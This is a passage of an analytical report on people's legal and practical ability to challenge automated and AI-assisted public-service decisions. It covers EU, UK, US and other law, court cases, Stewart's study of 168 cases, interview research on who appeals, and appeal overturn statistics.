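Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, covers more decisions because it also applies when software did not decide alone. If an authority relies on a high-risk system and the result seriously affects someone, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but Article 86 gives them no right to have the decision changed. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes judging eligibility for public benefits and helping to examine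 asylum claims.

The dates have moved because of the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to cut businesses' compliance costs (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). Only the part on AI has become law. It postponed the main duties on high-risk systems, such as risk management and human oversight, by 16 months to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI was not postponed and has applied since 2 August 2026, so an agency must now tell a claimant that she is talking to a chatbot. Those who build and run the system that judges her eligibility have until December 2027 to meet the stricter duties.

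It is less clear when she can use Article 86. The article is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, but it covers only systems the Act classes as high-risk. An agency could therefore argue that the right has no practical effect until December 2027.

A duty that starts at the end of 2027 does not help a claimant whom an agency wrongly refuses in 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU only gained more time. She thinks the Act requires too much of companies, and to them a delay may well look cosmetic.

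The part of the omnibus that would amend the GDPR is still a proposal. The Commission wanted to reword Article 22 as a list of conditions under which software may decide alone, and to let companies automate a contract decision even where a person could have made it. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that EU governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 and will next negotiate with the European Parliament. Until the two sides agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

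### What changed in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten the part on automated decisions. The old rule banned organisations from letting software make significant decisions alone unless an exception applied. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has generally allowed such decisions, provided the organisation tells the person, lets them comment, and gives them a way to contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

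A stricter rule covers decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. Without explicit consent, an agency needs legal authority and a substantial public interest. Elena's claim is based on her back injury, so she would have this extra protection, but a claimant whose benefit depends only on income would not. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, which lets a government narrow the rights without a new Act.

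People who already know that software refused them keep the right to contest the decision. For them, it is too strong to say the Act "decimated" protections, as the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch did, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The bigger loss is that an agency no longer has to find an exception before it automates most decisions.

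### Due process in the United States

The United States has no general federal right to challenge an automated decision. Claimants rely on the Constitution, which bars the government from taking someone's property without due process of law. Courts treat benefits that a person already receives as a kind of property, but the Supreme Court has never settled whether first-time applicants have the same protection.

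In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court set out how to decide what procedures due process requires. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after officials reviewed a questionnaire and medical reports, and he argued that they owed him a hearing first. The Court weighed what he stood to lose, the risk of a mistake and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the cost to the government. It ruled against Eldridge because it thought medical reports were reliable enough for officials to decide on paper, and he could still have a hearing afterwards.

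Roughly, the test is that a safeguard is worth having if rL > c, where r is the reduction in the chance of a wrongful decision, L is the claimant's loss from one, and c is the cost per case. Suppose that showing people the data an agency used would cut wrongful terminations from 8 percent of cases to 4 percent, and a wrongful termination costs a family $3,000. The safeguard would be worth $120 a case, well above a cost of $50. Judges do not apply the formula this literally, and a week without food is hard to price. But secrecy about error rates matters in court because a claimant has to argue that the risk of a mistake is high, and usually only the agency knows that risk, as with Michigan's AI case reader.

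### The SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet rulings

In two cases about credit scores, the Court of Justice of the European Union has made the GDPR's rights stronger than the words "based solely on automated processing" suggest.

A lender refused a woman a loan because of her score from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. It gave her the score and a general description of its method but kept secret how much weight it gave each factor. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would not owe the customer an explanation, and the lender would not have one to give.

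The DWP's model refers some requests for benefit advances for checking. The SCHUFA ruling is of limited use to these claimants, because a referral usually causes only a short delay and UK courts no longer have to follow new EU rulings.

The second case began when a mobile phone company turned down an Austrian customer for a contract costing €10 a month, after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data to reach the result. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, but not to send her a complex formula. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the secret against the customer's rights.

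This ruling is more useful for someone with little technical skill. If the company tells her, "With two fewer late payments, we would have accepted you," she can check the late payments against her bank statements. But she has to trust the company that fewer late payments would have changed the decision, and the company chooses which changes to mention.

### Whether an AI-written summary is an automated decision

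Neither ruling involved generative AI. Suppose an official turns Elena down after reading an AI-written summary that doesn't mention that she has to lie down after climbing the stairs. Her lawyer could argue from the SCHUFA case that the summary was the real decision, because the official drew strongly on it. The same gap would appear, because the official could not explain why the software left this out.

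The agency could reasonably argue that the summary contains no verdict, so an official still has to compare it with the rules and decide whether Elena qualifies. That takes judgement, even when the official does it badly. A lender, by contrast, can apply a credit score without further thought because the score is already a verdict on the person. On this view, the official made a human decision on poor evidence, as officials did long before AI.

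Whether the decision counts as automated probably depends on what the official had access to and what she read. If she read the transcript and used the summary as a reminder, a court would be unlikely to call the result automated. If she had only the summary, and it contained a line such as "applicant can manage stairs and does not meet the mobility condition", she would be doing little more than a lender who applies a cut-off score. Most decisions will fall between these two cases, and an agency's records may not show whether anyone opened the transcript.

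Organisations often misjudge whether their own decisions are solely automated. The UK's data protection regulator spoke to 30 employers about recruitment software and found that many were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

Article 86 of the AI Act applies regardless of who really decided, but it covers only high-risk systems. The Act exempts some systems from that category if they only perform a preparatory task, and a supplier could describe a summariser that way. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, but courts have also yet to decide whether summarising a woman's health and daily life counts as profiling.

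Elena may do better with an older right, which lets anyone ask an organisation in the EU or the UK for a copy of the personal data it holds about them, whether or not a decision was automated. Her request should cover both the recording and the summary, and she would not have to prove anything about the software. There are exceptions. In the UK, for example, the Home Office can withhold data if disclosing it would be likely to harm immigration control.

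The main weakness is timing. An organisation normally has a month to answer a request, or longer if the request is complex, and a claimant normally has a month to ask the DWP to reconsider a decision. If Elena waits for the recording before she challenges the decision, she may miss her deadline. She would need to know that she can challenge first and send the evidence later.

### What evidence won in Idaho, Arkansas and Spain

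Idaho's Medicaid programme used a statistical formula, fitted to past records, to set annual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When budgets fell and families asked why, the state said the formula was a trade secret. Some of them sued in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and a federal court made the state disclose the formula. Experts then found that the state had discarded most of its records because of errors and gaps, and had built the formula on the small number left. In 2016 the judge ruled that the formula was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of their budgets, which violated due process.

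The families needed the formula, the data behind it, and statisticians who could explain to a judge what was wrong. The ACLU of Idaho, a civil liberties group, organised all this for them. A parent acting alone could have done little with the same evidence.

The Arkansas home-care case relied on simpler evidence. In 2016 the state stopped letting nurses judge how many hours of care a disabled person needed at home and instead used an algorithm that sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment. Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, was among those who sued, represented by Legal Aid of Arkansas. Their lawyers compared the state's public notice of the new rules with what the state had done. They won because the notice had not properly explained that an algorithm would set people's hours.

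The litigation exposed errors that nobody receiving a letter could have found. The Verge reported in 2018 that the software had failed to account properly for diabetes and had miscoded cerebral palsy, cutting the hours of hundreds of people. In another case, an assessor had recorded that an amputee had no foot problems because his foot was missing, so even software without bugs would have calculated the wrong hours for him.

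Courts elsewhere have also struck down systems without deciding whether they were accurate. Poland sorted job seekers into three categories and gave little help to those it placed furthest from the labour market. Its constitutional court ruled against the system in 2019 because parliament had not authorised this use of personal data, according to Human Rights Watch's *How the EU’s Flawed Artificial Intelligence Regulation Endangers the Social Safety Net*. In the Netherlands, the court also held the secrecy of SyRI, a fraud-detection system, against the government. Lawyers have good reason to look first for a missing notice or a missing law, because either is far easier to prove than a statistical error. But a government that loses on these grounds can pass the law, publish the notice and bring back the same formula.

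In September 2025 Spain's Supreme Court ordered the government to give the group Civio access to the source code of BOSCO, the software that decides who gets help with energy bills. Civio had found that BOSCO was wrongly refusing people this help, and it asked for the code in 2018. The government refused, and two courts upheld the refusal on grounds of intellectual property and security. The Supreme Court reversed those decisions, holding that the public has a strong interest in checking software that decides who gets a social benefit.

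Source code is excellent evidence about a rule-based system. If BOSCO treats a widow's pension wrongly, a programmer can find the faulty rule in the code. Source code is much less useful with a language model. Reading the code that runs Elena's summariser would not explain why it left out a sentence. Her lawyer would want the transcript, the summary, the standing instructions given to the model and a record of which version the agency used. The Home Office refuses to publish the standing instructions for its asylum summariser, and the BOSCO ruling is not binding in Britain.

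Many claimants get a letter explaining the decision and go no further. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) describe a tool they built to check whether letters about California's food assistance give a legally valid reason. A language model turns the programme's regulations into formal rules. A logic program then tests whether the agency's explanation and the facts of the case can both be true under those rules and, if not, identifies the rule that the explanation breaks. They tried it on 50 appeal decisions and found that an explanation could look complete to a reader but fail to meet the legal requirements.

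The tool checks the explanation, so a bad result does not mean the decision was wrong. The cases all came from people who had appealed, and the researchers chose them to cover five kinds of eligibility rule, so the results cannot show how common defective letters are. But an advice centre could use a similar tool to spot a weak letter in minutes, without access to the agency's software.

### Australian disability budgets and limits on what a tribunal can change

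Proving a mistake only helps if somebody has the power to correct it. In Britain, an independent tribunal that hears a benefits appeal can look at the evidence afresh and replace the decision with its own. Elena could tell the tribunal about the lying down without having to prove anything about the summariser, and if it believed her, it could award the benefit.

Australia plans to weaken this kind of protection for people with disabilities. Guardian Australia reported in December 2025 that software would generate support budgets under the National Disability Insurance Scheme from a structured assessment, and that staff would have no discretion to change those budgets. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which hears appeals, could no longer alter a plan or restore funding, and could only send the person back for another assessment.

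The government is reasonably worried about consistency. When budgets depend on individual judgement, two people with the same needs can get very different amounts, and those who argue well may get more. A standard assessment could reduce that advantage. But suppose the assessment omits the help a man needs at night. If the tribunal agrees that he needs it and sends him back for a new assessment, the assessor will ask the same questions and the software will produce the same budget, so he will still have no help at night despite winning his appeal.

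Courts can leave a similar gap even when they have the power to order a change. The UK calculates Universal Credit from the wages that arrive within a set monthly period, so a worker whose two paydays fall in the same period can seem to have doubled her income. In 2020, an appeals court ordered the government to fix this for a limited number of claimants, but Human Rights Watch found that reports of similar errors persisted.

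### Stewart's study of 168 cases

Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, argues that the law has concentrated on explaining decisions when people mostly need evidence to fight them. He identifies five ways a challenge can fail:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Opacity | A rejection gives no reason |
| Explanation without evidence | An applicant learns that her credit history was too short but cannot check how the lender assessed it |
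| Evidence without a forum | A website removes a post and offers no appeal |
| A forum without standards | Reviewers can accept or reject an appeal as they like |
| Standards without remedies | A credit bureau admits an error but leaves it on the record |

Fixing one failure on the list may leave the others in place. The Australian tribunal's limited powers are a failure of remedy, which better explanations would not fix. Robodebt had the same fault on a larger scale, as it continued even though the government lost numerous appeals.

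To see how strongly evidence affects outcomes, Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory cases about algorithms from 2012 to 2025, in areas from hiring to policing. Of these, 120 had been resolved. People who had obtained some evidence about how the system worked succeeded in 101 of 109 cases (93 percent), compared with 1 of 11 (9 percent) for those who had obtained none. That one success came in California, where the state reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits after a public outcry, and evidence played no part.

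Good explanations seemed to make no difference. Among people with evidence, success rates were between 92 and 94 percent however well the organisation had explained its decision. All four people who had a detailed explanation but no evidence lost. These are very few cases, but they don't support the idea that an explanation is enough.

Six of the eight claims that failed even though the claimants had evidence were against online platforms, which American law largely shields from liability for what users post. The claimants in those six cases could show how the recommendation systems worked.

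Stewart states that the gap between 93 and 9 percent does not measure how much evidence would help the next claimant. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, so most people without evidence never appear in the data. A lawyer who obtains the records and finds nothing wrong will often drop the case, so it isn't counted as a loss. A judge may also be more willing to order disclosure when a claim already looks strong, in which case the strength of the claim leads to both the evidence and the win.

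The result is also partly circular. For borderline cases, he counted a claimant as having some access if she could make specific, testable claims about the system, and as having none if her claims stayed general, but a person who can say exactly what went wrong already has a better case. He also coded everything himself. When he recoded 50 cases two weeks later, he agreed with his earlier judgement on access in 47 of them, which shows that he was consistent but not that somebody else would have agreed.

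The paper is inconsistent about the number of resolved cases without access, the small group on which the comparison depends. One table has 11, another has 13, and the full list has 14. The text describes three of those 14, including a claim against the estate agency Redfin, as losses *despite* access. These discrepancies barely change the result, because 1 win in 14 is 7 percent. The 17 other people without evidence who were still waiting for an outcome could change it much more. If all of them won, the group's success rate would rise to 18 of 28, or 64 percent.

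In Stewart's list of government cases, which covers benefits, school grades and visas, all 20 resolved cases with access succeeded. They include Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Stewart counts the Dutch case as a success because it ended with the government resigning, but parents had lost in the Dutch courts for years before that. An outcome that follows a public inquiry is a success for accountability, but it is weak evidence of a single claimant's chances in the near future.

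The two groups also differed in resources. All 34 resolved cases brought by government agencies had access to evidence, compared with 23 of the 32 brought by people with a private lawyer or no lawyer. The people in those 32 cases had at least made a formal complaint, which most people never do.

### Letting people rerun a decision with changed inputs

Stewart proposes a right to experiment. After an adverse decision, a person would have 30 days to request access to a test version of the system, change their details and see whether the result changes. In his example, software scores a 58-year-old engineer 0.42 for a job that requires 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. The employer then has to justify the difference, without her having to prove age discrimination at that point.

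This would let people run a counterfactual test on the model that scored them, as journalists did with Rotterdam's. It goes further than the Dun & Bradstreet ruling because the person chooses which inputs to change. Each person would get 50 attempts, which is too few to map the whole system. The organisation would have to keep the version of the model that made the decision. If it didn't, the law would presume in the person's favour.

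The right would help Elena in one respect. A 3 on her payslip was misread as an 8, which helped to give her claim a high risk score. If she corrected the digit and the score fell, she would have strong evidence of what went wrong. But she would first have to see the figures the agency had used to know about the error.

She would also need permission to run the test. Stewart would give full access in areas such as housing, employment and credit, but he does not include benefits in any of his three tiers. For fraud detection, he would let only licensed representatives or regulators test a system, because fraudsters could otherwise learn how to avoid being flagged. This precaution is sensible, but it means Elena would again need to find a professional.

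Stewart accepts that many people would need help to devise useful experiments. He proposes a standard set of tests that runs on request, publicly funded testing services and a report in plain language, so that a person need only ask for the test and read the result. This would help a good deal, but organisations would have to provide other languages only if more than 5 percent of the people affected spoke them. Romanian speakers make up far less than 5 percent of England's population, so Elena would probably get her report in English.

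The proposal fits text-writing systems less well. His thresholds apply to changes in a score or ranking, and a summary has neither. Summaries also vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose the summariser mentions the lying down in 40 percent of attempts when Elena tells the story and 70 percent when a man tells the same story. To have a fair chance of detecting that difference, she would need about 25 attempts with each version, which would use up all 50 attempts on one question. She still could not rerun the official's part of the decision.

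A simpler right, verification, would serve Elena better. Stewart lists it alongside testing, and it means checking that the system handled a person's information correctly. If the agency sent Elena the summary next to the transcript, in a language she reads well, she could find the missing sentence without experiments. Researchers and regulators could then run the repeated tests, since they have the time and can look for patterns across thousands of people.

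### Gaps in redress in the UK

In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, concluded that existing UK law does not reliably protect people whom AI systems harm. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes the law as "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to co-ordinate them, so some people who are harmed will have no way of getting redress. People often don't know that AI played any part in what happened to them. The committee thought the risks were particularly acute for minority ethnic groups.

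*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) calls for an AI Act with a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses, prior approval for other systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and stronger rules on automated decisions. It also says that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" does not amount to meaningful human involvement. If Parliament wrote that into law, an agency would find it harder to defend a decision when an official had hurriedly signed off an AI-written summary, though someone would still have to show that the official had rushed.

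The committee would also require organisations to say when they use AI in significant decisions and what they use it for (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*). An asylum applicant would then learn that a language model had summarised his interview, but he would still need to see the summary to find a mistake in it.

The government has so far emphasised economic growth and left AI to existing regulators, at least 13 of which have some responsibility for it. In July 2024 it promised legislation on the most powerful AI models, but no bill has appeared. There is a case for caution, since data protection, equality and administrative law already apply to benefits software, and a new regulator would take years to build. But those laws mainly help people who find out that something went wrong and can act on it.

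The government's reply to the committee was due on 14 November 2026. It had not appeared by 17 November, when campaigners used Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) to urge the Prime Minister to introduce a bill. The group's earlier paper, *Rights vulnerability* (2026), backed the view that individuals should not carry the burden of identifying and challenging harmful systems. A regulator that inspected the asylum summariser on its own initiative could find errors that no applicant knows to look for. But it could not reopen each refusal, so applicants would still need a tribunal with the power to do that.

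## Surveys, interviews and appeal figures on who challenges decisions

A tribunal can correct a wrong decision only if someone appeals. Many people never appeal, and those who do differ from those who don't, so the number of appeals and their success rate are a poor guide to how often agencies get decisions wrong. Interviews help explain who drops out and why.

### The steps of a challenge

To get her refusal overturned, Elena has to understand the letter, believe the office could be wrong, gather evidence, file before the deadline and bear the wait for an answer. She could win without knowing that software was involved, but she would need to know this to dispute the misread payslip.

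Small disadvantages multiply over several steps. Suppose a challenge takes five steps, and people in one group have an 80 percent chance of getting through each step, while people in another have a 50 percent chance. About 33 percent of the first group will finish (0.8 to the fifth power), compared with about 3 percent of the second. The first group is therefore about ten times as likely to finish, although it is only 1.6 times as likely to pass any single step.

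This calculation unrealistically assumes that people who complete one step are no more likely than others to complete the next. Someone who has worked through the letter and collected the evidence is probably determined enough to post the form. If the same people failed at every step, 80 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other would finish. Actual completion rates for most programmes lie between these figures and the calculated ones, but agencies rarely publish data on where people give up.

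### Reading, language and digital skills

The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills tested adults in 31 countries and economies in 2022 and 2023. In literacy, 18 percent of adults in England and 28 percent in the United States scored at Level 1 or below, compared with an average of 26 percent. People at Level 1 can usually follow a short text that clearly marks the information they need. Understanding a refusal letter several pages long, with a points table and a deadline near the end, takes more skill than that.

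Digital skills are low too. According to the UK government's 2025 Digital Inclusion Action Plan, 1.6 million people were living offline and about a quarter of the population had the lowest level of digital capability. In the EU, Eurostat found that 56 percent of people aged 16 to 74 had at least basic digital skills in 2023. These surveys cover everyday tasks such as sending messages and finding information, and someone who can do those tasks may still not know what a data match is.

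*Designing Beyond Language* (Huang, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 25 million people in the United States speak English less than "very well". The researchers interviewed 14 people who help Spanish-speaking patients deal with American healthcare, and showed them storyboards of AI tools that translate or explain. The helpers saw some promise in the tools, but also described patients who read poorly, had unreliable access to technology or feared disclosing sensitive information. Written translation alone doesn't help patients who can't read Spanish, and those afraid of disclosure may not want to type their medical history into a chatbot in any language. The researchers chose to speak to helpers before patients, so these accounts of patients' fears are second-hand.

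People who cannot use a government website often pay someone else to use it for them. In *AI for eGovernance*, Amol and Wanzare (2026) spoke to 17 users and support staff of Kenyan government services. The national platform is mostly in English, with Swahili largely limited to headings. A tax support officer said that more than half of the tax site's traffic came from cyber cafés, where attendants explain the rules, sometimes incorrectly. Students described long queues and hurried typing, and some lost funding because of mistakes in their applications.

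The study is small and concerns applications more than appeals, but it identifies a problem that also affects appeals. When an attendant fills in the form, the applicant may not know what the attendant wrote. If the agency later refuses her because two answers conflict, she has to explain answers she never read.

### People who challenged and people who did not

DWP's *PIP Mandatory Reconsiderations* (2026) is unusual in covering both people who challenged a decision and people who did not. It reports interviews with 37 people who had applied for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a UK benefit that helps with the extra costs of disability. Seventeen had asked the department to reconsider its decision, a step called mandatory reconsideration that comes before an appeal to a tribunal. The other 20 had not.

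People who disagreed with the points they were given were the most likely to challenge the decision. Among those who didn't, some were content with the result, some were exhausted, and some thought a challenge would change nothing. Others could not remember reading that they could challenge the decision. One person expected a challenge to be harder than applying, because "if you challenge something, it's a fight".

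The practical obstacles had little to do with AI or computers. People could ask for a reconsideration only by phone or post, within a month. One caller spent about an hour and 45 minutes trying to get through. Another had to go into work while ill to print the form. People with limited English relied on relatives or translation apps to read the letter. One person who needed an interpreter had the line drop 20 minutes into the original assessment, and the assessor ran out of time to ask all the questions.

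Anger also led some people to challenge decisions. A few asked for a reconsideration mainly to complain, and one said they could live with getting the same decision again. So whether someone challenges a decision depends partly on their mood and energy, which don't reliably reflect the strength of their case. The interviews cannot show how common each reason is, and the researchers did not follow up to see who won.

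The same obstacles exist where no software is involved. For *Understanding Contestability on the Margins*, Karusala, Upadhyay and colleagues (2024) spoke to 29 people in and around villages near Chennai, India, and 15 in the Boston area. The participants included people seeking land deeds or affordable housing, the charity workers and lawyers who helped them, and officials. Neither the Indian offices nor the American housing authorities used algorithms for the decisions studied.

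An immigrant from El Salvador living in the Boston area was refused priority for housing. She did not want to appeal because she didn't like "to stir up trouble" and was grateful to be in the country. Her case manager persuaded her to appeal and guided her through it, and she won. Afterwards she still did not know why the authority had refused her. She was still afraid of bothering people and said she would not appeal again.

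People in the Indian villages had a more concrete reason to be afraid. Residents of one village said a local leader had moved them down the list for government housing because they had not backed him in an election. Officials also claimed they had never received applications. Local coordinators, who worked for a charity and came from the same tribal communities, kept dated copies and asked the official to sign them at each follow-up visit. Villagers who were nervous about speaking to officials alone were still willing to write joint letters or hold a sit-in.

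Lawyers in the Boston area changed the grounds of appeals. A tenant facing eviction might apologise and promise that the problem wouldn't happen again. A lawyer would say that the tenant had anxiety and depression, that a doctor was reviewing the medication, and that the authority should make allowance for a disability. The facts are much the same, but only the lawyer's version gives the authority a legal reason to change its mind. Karusala and colleagues found many of their participants through such helpers, so the study probably overstates how available help is.

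Even well-educated people want support in challenging decisions. In *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) showed 21 people who had rented out their homes a fictional letter from their own city. The letter accused them of illegal holiday letting, said officials used an AI system, and warned of a fine of up to €21,750. Seven participants knew a lot about AI, seven knew something and seven knew little.

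All 21 participants wanted to know why the city suspected them. The researchers then gave them an information sheet like those cities publish about their algorithms, including a list of factors that had raised the score, such as "Street code +3.87". This did not help, because people can't rebut a factor like a street code. "Don't give me these numbers," said one participant, who wanted to know which rule they had broken. Most of those who knew little about AI had no interest in how the model worked, because they didn't see how they could use the information. Participants with experience of AI fairness wanted to question the weights and how developers had built the system.

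Many participants wanted an independent third party to ask questions on their behalf, and some would have challenged the system itself only as part of a group. They were comfortable people facing an imaginary fine, and they included five computer scientists and four people with a background in law. Someone who has just lost her income and reads the local language slowly is likely to need a mediator more than they do.

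### When nobody answers the phone

Some people fail to complete a required step because the agency has made it almost impossible. In Missouri, applicants for SNAP food assistance must have an interview, normally by ringing the state's call centre. Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026), in *Due Process on Hold*, analyse figures from *Holmes v. Knodell*, a federal lawsuit over the state's phone lines. Callers abandoned 32 percent of the calls that reached the interview queue. Some plaintiffs had rung ten or twenty times without getting through. Nearly half of the state's refusals were for procedural reasons such as a missed interview.

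A judge ruled that the state was wrongly denying benefits, because a refusal could depend on whether an applicant got through by phone. The unfairness came from too many callers and too few staff, not from any rule or model in the software that singled people out. It would have most affected people who pay for calls by the minute or can't stay on hold at work.

Commercial call centres often plan their staffing with a formula that assumes callers who give up won't ring back, but hungry people do. If 1,000 people need an interview, callers abandon 32 percent of calls, and everyone who gives up keeps trying until they get through, the centre will receive about 1,470 calls (1,000 divided by 0.68). An agency that plans for 1,000 calls will have too few staff, which causes more people to hang up and ring again. Daw and colleagues built a model that includes these repeat calls, so an agency can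 work out, for example, how much shortening interviews would make up for staff it can't hire.

### Which barrier matters most

Knowledge of AI seems to matter least. The woman from El Salvador won without understanding her refusal, and the PIP claimants struggled with printers and waiting on hold. The landlords who knew little about AI still asked what they had done wrong, which was the right question. Technical knowledge becomes important when the fault is in the system itself, as with a model that treats a street as suspicious. Few people can investigate that alone, even if they are good with computers.

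Ordinary reading ability matters more, because a person who misses the deadline in the letter never gets to use her other advantages. Money can help overcome many of the other obstacles by paying for an adviser or covering a day off work or a few months without the benefit. Someone with no savings may accept a lower award now rather than wait for the chance of a higher one next year.

Claimants may not challenge a refusal because they trust the office too much to doubt it, or don't trust it enough to think a challenge would help. Fear can stop even someone who understands the letter, has the evidence and expects to win. A clearer explanation would not have reassured the villagers whose leader had punished them for their votes.

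The interviews suggest that a trusted helper is the most useful support, since one person can read the letter, keep track of the deadline and ease the claimant's fear. None of these studies compared having a helper with other kinds of support. An agency could test this by randomly offering some refused claimants a clearer letter, some an extra month and some an adviser, then comparing how many in each group challenged the decision and how many won.

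Trials of simpler changes to the application process show that such experiments are feasible. Daw and colleagues report that letting SNAP applicants in Los Angeles call for an interview when it suited them raised approvals by 6 percent. In Boulder County, Colorado, text messages about flexible interviews made people 10 percent more likely to complete an interview than mailed reminders did. These gains came from fitting the process around people's lives and required no software training.

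### Appeal and overturn rates

People who reach a tribunal often win. *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), from the UK's Ministry of Justice, covers April to June 2026. In the United States, the health policy organisation KFF analysed 2023 refusals by private insurers in two public programmes: Medicare Advantage, which covers mostly older people, and HealthCare.gov, the federal marketplace for people who buy their own insurance.

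| Decisions under appeal | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|
| PIP, at a hearing | 67% |
| Employment and Support Allowance, at a hearing | 46% |
| Universal Credit, at a hearing | 45% |
| UK asylum and protection | 39% |
| Medicare Advantage, refusals to approve treatment in advance | 82% |
| HealthCare.gov insurers, refused claims | 44% |

None of these figures separates decisions that software shaped from decisions that people made alone. They also count different things. The Medicare figure includes partial successes, and both American figures include appeals that the insurers decided themselves, while the British figures come from independent tribunals.

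The 67 percent figure for PIP covers only decisions that reached a tribunal hearing, so it doesn't mean that two-thirds of all PIP decisions are wrong. *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), the department's own statistics, shows that tribunal hearings have overturned only 3 percent of initial decisions. That isn't the error rate either, because it counts every decision that nobody took to a tribunal as if it were right, and the initial decisions include those that gave people everything they had asked for. About a third of those who complete a reconsideration go on to appeal. In 19 percent of these appeals, the department changes the decision in the claimant's favour before any hearing, so the 67 percent excludes these successful claimants.

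The success rate of appeals cannot give the error rate of the original decisions. In a hypothetical example, an office refuses 1,000 people, of whom 200 qualify. If 30 percent of those wrongly refused and 5 percent of the others appeal, the tribunal receives 60 appeals from people who qualify and 40 from people who don't. It decides every case correctly and overturns 60 percent of the refusals it reviews, although only 20 percent of all refusals were wrong.

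A second office refuses 1,000 people, of whom 500 qualify. Its letters are harder to understand, so only 12 percent of the wrongly refused appeal, along with 8 percent of the others. The tribunal again receives 60 appeals from people who qualify and 40 from people who don't, so its overturn rate is still 60 percent. But half of this office's refusals were wrong, and 440 people who qualified did not appeal and received nothing.

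The overturn rate is ew / (ew + (1 − e)r), where e is the share of refusals that are wrong, w is the share of wrongly refused people who appeal, and r is the share of rightly refused people who appeal. The tribunal's records show the overturn rate, but not e, w or r. An agency could estimate e by having independent officials decide a random sample of refused cases again, whether or not anyone had appealed.

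Tribunals also often hear evidence that the first official never saw. A PIP claimant who brings a new letter from a consultant may win even though the original decision was reasonable given the evidence available at the time. The appeal system has worked in that case, but the win doesn't prove that the official or the software made a mistake.

Many wrong decisions can still go unchallenged. In 2023 Medicare Advantage insurers refused about 3.2 million requests in full or in part, and patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7 percent of the refusals. That left about 2.8 million unchallenged. If those were wrong only a quarter as often as the ones that went to appeal, well over half a million patients were wrongly denied care, nearly twice as many as won on appeal. On HealthCare.gov, people appealed against fewer than 1 percent of refused claims, so the results of those appeals are an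 even weaker guide to how many of the other refusals were wrong.

Daw and colleagues cite work on American disability benefits by the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who concluded that burdensome appeals reveal only a small fraction of an agency's errors. He wanted agencies to manage accuracy across the whole system instead of leaving claimants to find the mistakes one at a time.

Fees and time limits also remove cases before a judge considers them. Of the cases the UK's immigration and asylum tribunal closed between April and June 2026, it struck out 17 percent because nobody had paid the fee, up from 9 percent a year earlier. Another 9 percent were invalid or late. Some of these appellants may have given up on weak cases and others may not have had the money, but the figures do not distinguish between them.

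Benefit appeals that ended in the same three months had taken 37 weeks on average, and asylum appeals had taken 72 weeks. A PIP claimant who waits 37 weeks goes most of a year without money towards the cost of being disabled, on top of the time the department took to reconsider.

### How generative AI can help

Language models are good at several tasks that claimants find too difficult. Elena could photograph her refusal letter, ask for a Romanian translation and find out the deadline. She could describe her day in her own words and get a letter explaining how her back injury affects each activity in the rules. She could do all this without speaking to anybody, which would help if she is afraid of the phone.

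Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, describe how an AI model can reduce the three kinds of administrative burden. It can reduce learning costs by explaining rules in plain language, compliance costs by filling in forms and tracking deadlines, and psychological costs by sparing people from repeating their story to each new official. The paper cites an estimate that about 1 percent of requests to Google's Gemini already concern dealings with government.

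Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues more ambitiously that AI could help outsiders oversee a government that has become too complicated for them to check. In his view, earlier technologies only partly helped because scarce human experts still had to read what they produced. AI can do some of that reading, so courts, legislators and the public could query a large file at little expense and find the assumptions behind a decision. He would also require agencies to document the purpose, testing and version of each AI system they use.

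The argument depends on people having the file. A model could compare Elena's interview transcript with the office's summary in seconds and point out that the summary leaves out the lying down. If she has only the refusal letter, the model can explain it clearly but can't show what went wrong.

Most trials so far have tested tools for advisers. The UK government and the charity Citizens Advice tested Caddy, which drafts answers for advisers and sends them to a supervisor for approval, on about 1,000 calls at six offices. The government reported that Caddy halved the time advisers waited for an answer. That could let advisers see more people, but faster answers don't necessarily mean that more people get what they are owed. Advisers can also accept wrong answers too readily, as the SNAP caseworkers in Los Angeles sometimes did.

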